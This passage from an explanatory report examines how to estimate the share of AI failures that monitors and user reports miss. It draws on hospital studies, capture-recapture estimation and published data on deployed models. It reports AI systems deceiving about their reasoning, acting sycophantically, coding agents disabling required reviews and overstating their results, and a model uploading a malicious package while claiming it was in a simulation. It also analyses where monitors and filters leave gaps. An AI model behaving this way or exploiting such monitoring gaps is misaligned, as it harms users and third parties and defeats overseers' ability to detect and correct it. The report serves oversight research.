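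The two review tools were tried on similar groups of 100 patients, and the faster tool found 1 adverse event while the slower one found 30. A hospital that used the faster tool to validate its staff reports would have found almost no unreported events.

Harm is common enough in hospitals that they can monitor it continuously with tiny samples. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a Swedish hospital that reviewed 20 random records a month for four years. By contrast, at the rate of missed failures in the running example, a company that read 20 unflagged interactions a month would find one missed failure about every 52 years.

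*Validation studies for population-based intervention coverage indicators* (Munos, Blanc and colleagues, 2018) covers a related problem, checking whether people answer health surveys correctly. It recommends sampling about 200 to 400 people who received a treatment and as many who did not, which gives a margin of error of five or six percentage points. The company in the running example would have to review two million interactions to collect even 200 failures by random sampling.

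Munos and colleagues also warn that validation may be impossible for very rare events. The studies they describe gave no estimate of sensitivity if fewer than five people fell into any of the four cells of the table comparing answers with the truth. Under that rule, there is a 90% chance that the company could publish an estimate of s after 100,000 reviews, and a 37% chance after 50,000.

A company could copy the hospital design to study a common type of failure. If 1% of interactions contained a slightly wrong answer, 30,000 random reviews would find about 300, as many events as the inspector general had. But the resulting estimate of s would be of little use for rarer failures, just as a hospital can't use its record on falls to judge how well its staff report fluid overload.

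## What has been measured in deployed AI systems

The closest AI counterpart to the hospital studies is a test of an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the agent's automated quality checks with what people found by reading whole conversations, including the agent's tool calls. All three authors work for Lumivate, the agent's vendor.

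A test driver simulated customers in 34 kinds of scenario, such as a large group order or a cancellation, sending five to nine messages per conversation. Complicated orders were overrepresented, and the automated checks do worst on those, so the checks would probably catch a larger share of the problems in ordinary traffic.

### An ordering agent and its release gate

An AI judge marks each conversation pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and can add a note about a suspected bug. A separate release gate determines whether the conversation counts as a failure.

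| Conversations | Problems people found | Caught automatically | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers 166 to 196 | 9 recurring patterns | 2 (22%) | 6% to 55% |
| Numbers 166 to 265 | 23 defects | 0 | 0% to 14% |

We can't average these percentages because the first row counts patterns, which are problems that recur across several conversations, and the second counts individual defects. Neither percentage estimates s, which counts faulty conversations. For another batch, numbers 1 to 160, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems and confirmed 85 after a verifier tried to refute each one, but the paper doesn't report recall.

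The numbering also suggests that the conversations in the first row are among the 100 in the second. If so, the gate can't have caught the two patterns, because it passed all 100. The paper credits the gate, but the two patterns were more likely found through the judge's log of low scores.

Zhang and colleagues traced the zero to how the gate works. It fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, does not reply or breaks a fixed rule, and it does not use the judge's scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate passed all 220. In an older set of 381, the gate failed 121 conversations, all because the agent had not replied.

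The judge also had no suitable category for most of its notes. Of its 125 notes, 114 were about the cart's contents or the order confirmation step, and it scored 113 of those as brand voice problems. Across all batches, half of the 30 patterns people found were in areas the judge's scoring sheet did not cover. In one scenario, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then asks the agent to confirm the order anyway, so a reviewer has to know whether the cart contains milk to judge the reply.

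Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detects the defect but the system then discards the observation. This goes beyond their evidence, because they do not report checking whether the judge's notes were correct. Two people separately labelled a sample of 80 conversations and flagged 16 (20%) between them. If the 220 conversations were similar, at most about a third of the judge's notes were correct, and a gate that acted on them would have failed more sound conversations than faulty ones.

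The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't work for a gate like this one, because it divides by q − f, and both are zero for a gate that never responds to quality. A count of zero flags can still put a limit on the true rate if the gate's sensitivity is known and above zero, although Zhang and colleagues argue more broadly that the true rate can't be inferred from such a count. If the company knew that its gate caught 20% of faulty conversations, zero flags in 100 conversations would put the flagged rate below 3% and the failure rate below 15%.

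### When an AI judge can replace people

Zhang and colleagues recommend using AI judges to catch known bugs that come back, and having people decide whether an agent is good. At Pinterest, by contrast, a language model labelled content almost as accurately as a trained reviewer, at about a twentieth of the cost.

Pinterest's model checks whether a single item breaks one written policy, and staff validated it before relying on it. The ordering agent's judge had to detect contradictions between messages several turns apart, using three vague categories, and nobody had measured its accuracy beforehand. Its failure shows the danger of trusting a judge without validating it, but is weak evidence that a validated judge couldn't do the same task. Zhang and colleagues propose showing the judge how the cart changes from turn to turn and adding the missing categories, but they have not tested either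 change.

AI graders are sometimes better reviewers than people. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), people checked factual claims that an AI grader with web access had already assessed, and the two agreed 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had. The card includes no figures for that inspection, and a model with web access is better suited to looking up facts than to keeping track of a customer's order. Still, a company that treats the human labels as correct would count some of the grader's correct findings as false alarms.

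### Deception rates for two OpenAI models

The same card contains one of the few published failure rates for realistic traffic. OpenAI ran a monitor over a large set of conversations chosen to represent real use of two models, o3 and a near-final version of GPT-5's reasoning model. The monitor checked each model's private reasoning and flagged responses that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%.

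If both figures held for the production conversations, we could multiply each flagged rate by 0.81 to remove false alarms and divide by 0.84 to account for missed cases. The results, 4.6% and 2.0%, are almost the same as the flagged rates because the two errors nearly cancel.

But precision depends on how common deception is, and the card does not give the share of deceptive conversations in the internal set. If half were deceptive, a monitor with that precision and recall would wrongly flag about 20% of the honest ones. In production it flagged only 2.1% of all GPT-5 responses, so its false positive rate there can't have been much above 2.1%. Either less than about a tenth of the internal set was deceptive, or its honest conversations were harder to judge than those in production. In the second case, the recall of 84% may not apply to production either.

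The comparison between the models is also uncertain. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of honest responses from both models, the true rates would be about 4.6% for o3 and 1.3% for GPT-5, a larger improvement than the raw figures suggest. But if its recall on GPT-5 was only half its recall on o3, most of the apparent improvement would disappear. The flagged responses also include minor cases. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one category, failing to cite sources when instructed to, and in many of those cases there were no relevant sources to cite.

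OpenAI measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in a random sample of live responses. In early tests, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5's main model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Such relative changes can be accurate even if the grader misses many cases, provided that it misses the same share for both models and raises few false alarms. These figures do not show how common sycophancy was or how much of it users reported.

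### What it means that the monitor caught every reported case

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents has covered far more traffic. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that the monitor had checked tens of millions of runs over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. Many of these were caused by red-teaming, in which OpenAI's own staff deliberately provoke misbehaviour.

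That is between about one and ten alerts per 100,000 runs, depending on what "tens of millions" means, and the rate of confirmed failures in ordinary work must be lower. These figures correspond to the reported rate, ρ, not the true failure rate. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how many failures the monitor misses on open-ended real traffic.

OpenAI's best evidence on that question is the claim that the monitor flagged everything employees reported. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports, k, which the article does not give. If a monitor catches all of k independent failures, the 95% lower bound on its recall for failures of that kind is 0.05^(1/k), which is 55% for five reports, 86% for 20 and 94% for 50.

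Even with 50 reports, the bound would apply only to failures that employees notice and report. If employees noticed and reported one failure in ten, and the monitor caught all of those but only 10% of the rest, it would pass OpenAI's test every time, but its recall across all failures would be 19%.

The test has some value because it could have embarrassed OpenAI, since a single missed report would have exposed a gap. It would be more informative with the ratings that the monitor gave the reported cases, because a case with a low rating might never have reached a human reviewer. It would also help to know whether employees filed their reports before they heard about any alert.

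### Estimating the total from two overlapping channels

OpenAI's comparison resembles capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch carries marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of the population.

For AI failures, let n₁ be the number that the monitor caught, n₂ the number that users reported and n₁₂ the number that appear in both lists. If users are as likely to report a failure that the monitor caught as one that it missed, n₁₂/n₂ estimates the monitor's recall. Dividing n₁ by that recall gives the estimated total:

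total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂.

The table applies this to two versions of the running example, both with 1,000 failures and 200 confirmed reports. In the version on the right, 700 of the failures cannot be detected by either channel.

| | Independent channels | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that the channels can detect | 1,000 | 300 |
| Caught by the monitor, n₁ | 150 | 150 |
| Reported by users, n₂ | 59 | 100 |
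| In both lists, n₁₂ | 9 | 50 |
| Caught by at least one channel | 200 | 200 |
| Estimated total | 983 | 300 |
| Relative standard error | 30% | 8% |
| Estimated s (true value 20%) | 20% | 67% |

When the channels are independent, the method is about as precise as reading 100,000 unflagged interactions and takes almost no work. When they share a blind spot, it overstates their performance by more than a factor of three. The shared blind spot also increases the overlap between the channels, which makes the wrong estimate look more precise than the right one.

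The blind spot need not be total to cause this error. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the monitor and the users catch a particular failure. On average, the method multiplies the true total by roughly

mean(p₁) × mean(p₂) / mean(p₁p₂).

If obvious failures are easier for both channels to catch, the factor's denominator is larger than its numerator, so the estimated total is too low and s is too high. In the right-hand column, the factor is 0.15 × 0.10 / 0.05, or 0.3. If the channels tend to catch different failures, the estimated total is too high and s is too low.

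A separate problem is that very small overlaps make the estimates imprecise. In the Dutch hospital study, staff reported ten adverse events and patients reported nine, with one in common, which gives an estimated total of 90. The medical records contained 498. That figure falls within the estimate's 95% interval, but the interval runs from the 18 known events to about 3,600, which is so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative.

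If, as OpenAI claims, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported, then n₁₂ equals n₂, and the estimated total is the number of failures the monitor caught. Its estimated recall is therefore 100%, but we would also expect that result if employees and the monitor noticed only the same obvious failures.

The two people who labelled the ordering agent's conversations provide a similar example. One flagged 15 conversations and the other nine, with eight in both lists. Capture-recapture estimates a total of about 17, one more than the 16 they found between them. That estimate may be too low, because both people read the same transcripts with the same written guide and could both have missed any defect that the guide left out or the transcripts did not show.

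Reviewing a random sample of all traffic, instead of relying on users' reports, avoids the problem. The sample is independent by design because a failure's chance of being in it does not depend on how obvious the failure is. Reviewers may still overlook subtle failures, but unlike users, they read every interaction in the sample.

### Searches that came close

As of October 2026, no developer or outside evaluator seems to have published a study that estimates s by having people read a random sample of unflagged interactions. One may exist in a little-noticed system card or risk report. Several published studies include part of this design.

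Anthropic may have had most of the data needed to estimate s for sycophancy. The Indian news site ThePrint reports that Anthropic's study of sycophancy used one million randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations and 100,000 conversations with user feedback, from March and April 2026. Anthropic could estimate s for its feedback channel by checking how many of the sycophantic conversations in the random sample had also drawn a complaint.

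*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an outside evaluation by the research organisation Transluce, used Claude Opus 5 as a judge to review 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and Transluce's own work. In about 1.9% of sessions, the judge found severe cases of agents weakening the checks on their work, for example by switching off a required review before merging code. In about 1.8%, it found severe cases of agents overstating what they had achieved.

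Transluce mainly wanted to avoid false alarms. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to refute every severe finding, which could only lower the count. People refined the judge's instructions by checking the cases it had called severe in 100 random sessions, and compared its results with a small hand-labelled set. At a rate of about 2%, 100 random sessions would contain only about two severe cases of each behaviour, too few to measure how many the judge misses. The true rates could therefore be noticeably higher. The cases were also heavily clustered, with almost half of the severe evasion cases coming from one user, so the rate for other groups of users could be quite different.

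The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run for 11 months on exchanges between Anthropic's models and about 50,000 contractors. After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message from the contractors, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 from red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The article does not mention anyone reading the transcripts that the model had not marked.

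A random review of those transcripts would not have helped much. If staff had read 3,000 random exchanges and found nothing, 1 in 1,000 exchanges, or 133,000 in total, could still have been dangerous and missed. To rule out 100 missed exchanges, they would have had to read about four million. Planting dangerous conversations in the data and counting how many Sonnet 5 flagged would have been more practical, despite the weaknesses of planted failures.

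A failure can go unreported because a search leaves out the transcripts that contain it. This happened when Anthropic checked its cybersecurity tests, not customer traffic, for models that had reached the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026. In August, while preparing files for METR, staff noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, in which Claude also had access. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when the company knows of it.

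Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. With four out of four found, the 95% lower bound on the search's recall is only 47%, and even that is too high because Anthropic already knew of all four when it ran the search.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested new monitors that review such reasoning after the event, but they missed this case because they wrongly concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Human readers can make a similar mistake. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, but it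 later wrote that it had relied too heavily on what the models claimed to believe.

### Privacy and retention

Random review conflicts with how companies protect users' privacy. OpenAI's monitor reads everything the company's internal coding agents do, but people see only the interactions that look problematic. In the running example, reviewers would have to read about 12,500 unflagged conversations, nearly all of them harmless, for each missed failure they found.

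A company could have an AI model read the random sample and send only suspected failures to human reviewers. This protects privacy, but any failures the model misses stay hidden unless people also read some of the conversations it didn't flag. The company could ask users for permission to read theirs, although users who agree may use the system differently from those who refuse.

Anthropic's research tool, Anthropic Insights, uses Claude to read a sample of conversations and answer fixed questions about each one. The tool groups similar answers to open questions and applies a minimum group size. If it withholds smaller groups, as tools with such minimums usually do, a failure that occurs eight times in 100,000 conversations might never appear. The tool adds up multiple-choice answers, so a researcher could count a particular failure by asking whether each conversation contained it. That count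 would still depend on Claude's error rates, which are unknown.

Outside evaluators may be able to get more direct access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation. Anthropic has also agreed to give METR wide-ranging access to transcripts and employees for its investigation of the four incidents. Such an agreement could let the evaluator choose the random sample, which would prevent the company from steering reviewers away from awkward cases.

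Deleted logs can also leave gaps in the sample. If a company keeps conversations for 30 days and samples them at the end of the quarter, it can draw only from the last third of the traffic. Sampling every day solves this, but the company then has to keep the chosen conversations until someone reads them. If users delete conversations that went badly, even a daily sample may contain too few failures.

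The flags also need to be kept. In the contractor case, the setting that switched off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic could search again only because it still had the raw transcripts.

### Traffic and harm that the logs do not show

Less than 0.1% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents goes unmonitored, mainly because it comes from unusual or local setups. Rare failures can easily go undetected even in so small a share. In the running example, 0.1% of traffic is 10,000 interactions. If one in ten of these contained a failure, that would add 1,000 failures to the 1,000 in the rest of the traffic.

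Unmonitored traffic may well be riskier than the rest. The cybersecurity tests in which Claude attacked real systems ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse. The models had instructions to attack a target, so monitoring was more important in these runs than in most. Anthropic also corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) to say that its red-teaming covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

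According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report, AI monitors at the company check all of some kinds of traffic but only 0.02% of the traffic that fits no listed category. If no other channel covers that remainder, s for it can't exceed 0.02%. The 0.02% would still be useful for estimating the failure rate if it were a random sample, but the coverage is inconsistent, so it may not be representative.

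After further filtering, about 50 runs a week reach Anthropic's researchers. Even if they picked all 50 at random instead, they would read only 2,600 a year. If they found no failures in a year, they could conclude only that failures occur in fewer than about 1 in 870 runs.

A company can look for gaps in its logs by comparing them with records from another source, such as the computing time it billed or paid for. If the logs account for less usage than the bills do, some traffic is missing from the sampling frame. This check might also reveal test runs that nobody thought to include.

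Other failures appear in the logs, but the harm happens elsewhere. A reviewer can see in a transcript that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a package, but the damage depends on who installed it. The package was online for about an hour, and Axios reports that 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, including one belonging to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware.

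Transluce had the same difficulty with ordinary coding sessions. Without the full codebase, its staff often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered. Users' reactions were an unreliable guide, because some sessions ended early and some users withdrew their complaints. The judge was instructed to call a case severe only if the transcript contained strong evidence, so it probably left out some severe cases whose consequences appeared later.

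To find such failures, a company can check the sampled interactions against other records, such as refunds, reversed code changes or security alerts. This takes more work per interaction, and the company has to link the records to the right conversation. But it could reveal problems that nobody mentioned in the chat, such as an order that went to the wrong address or a deleted file.
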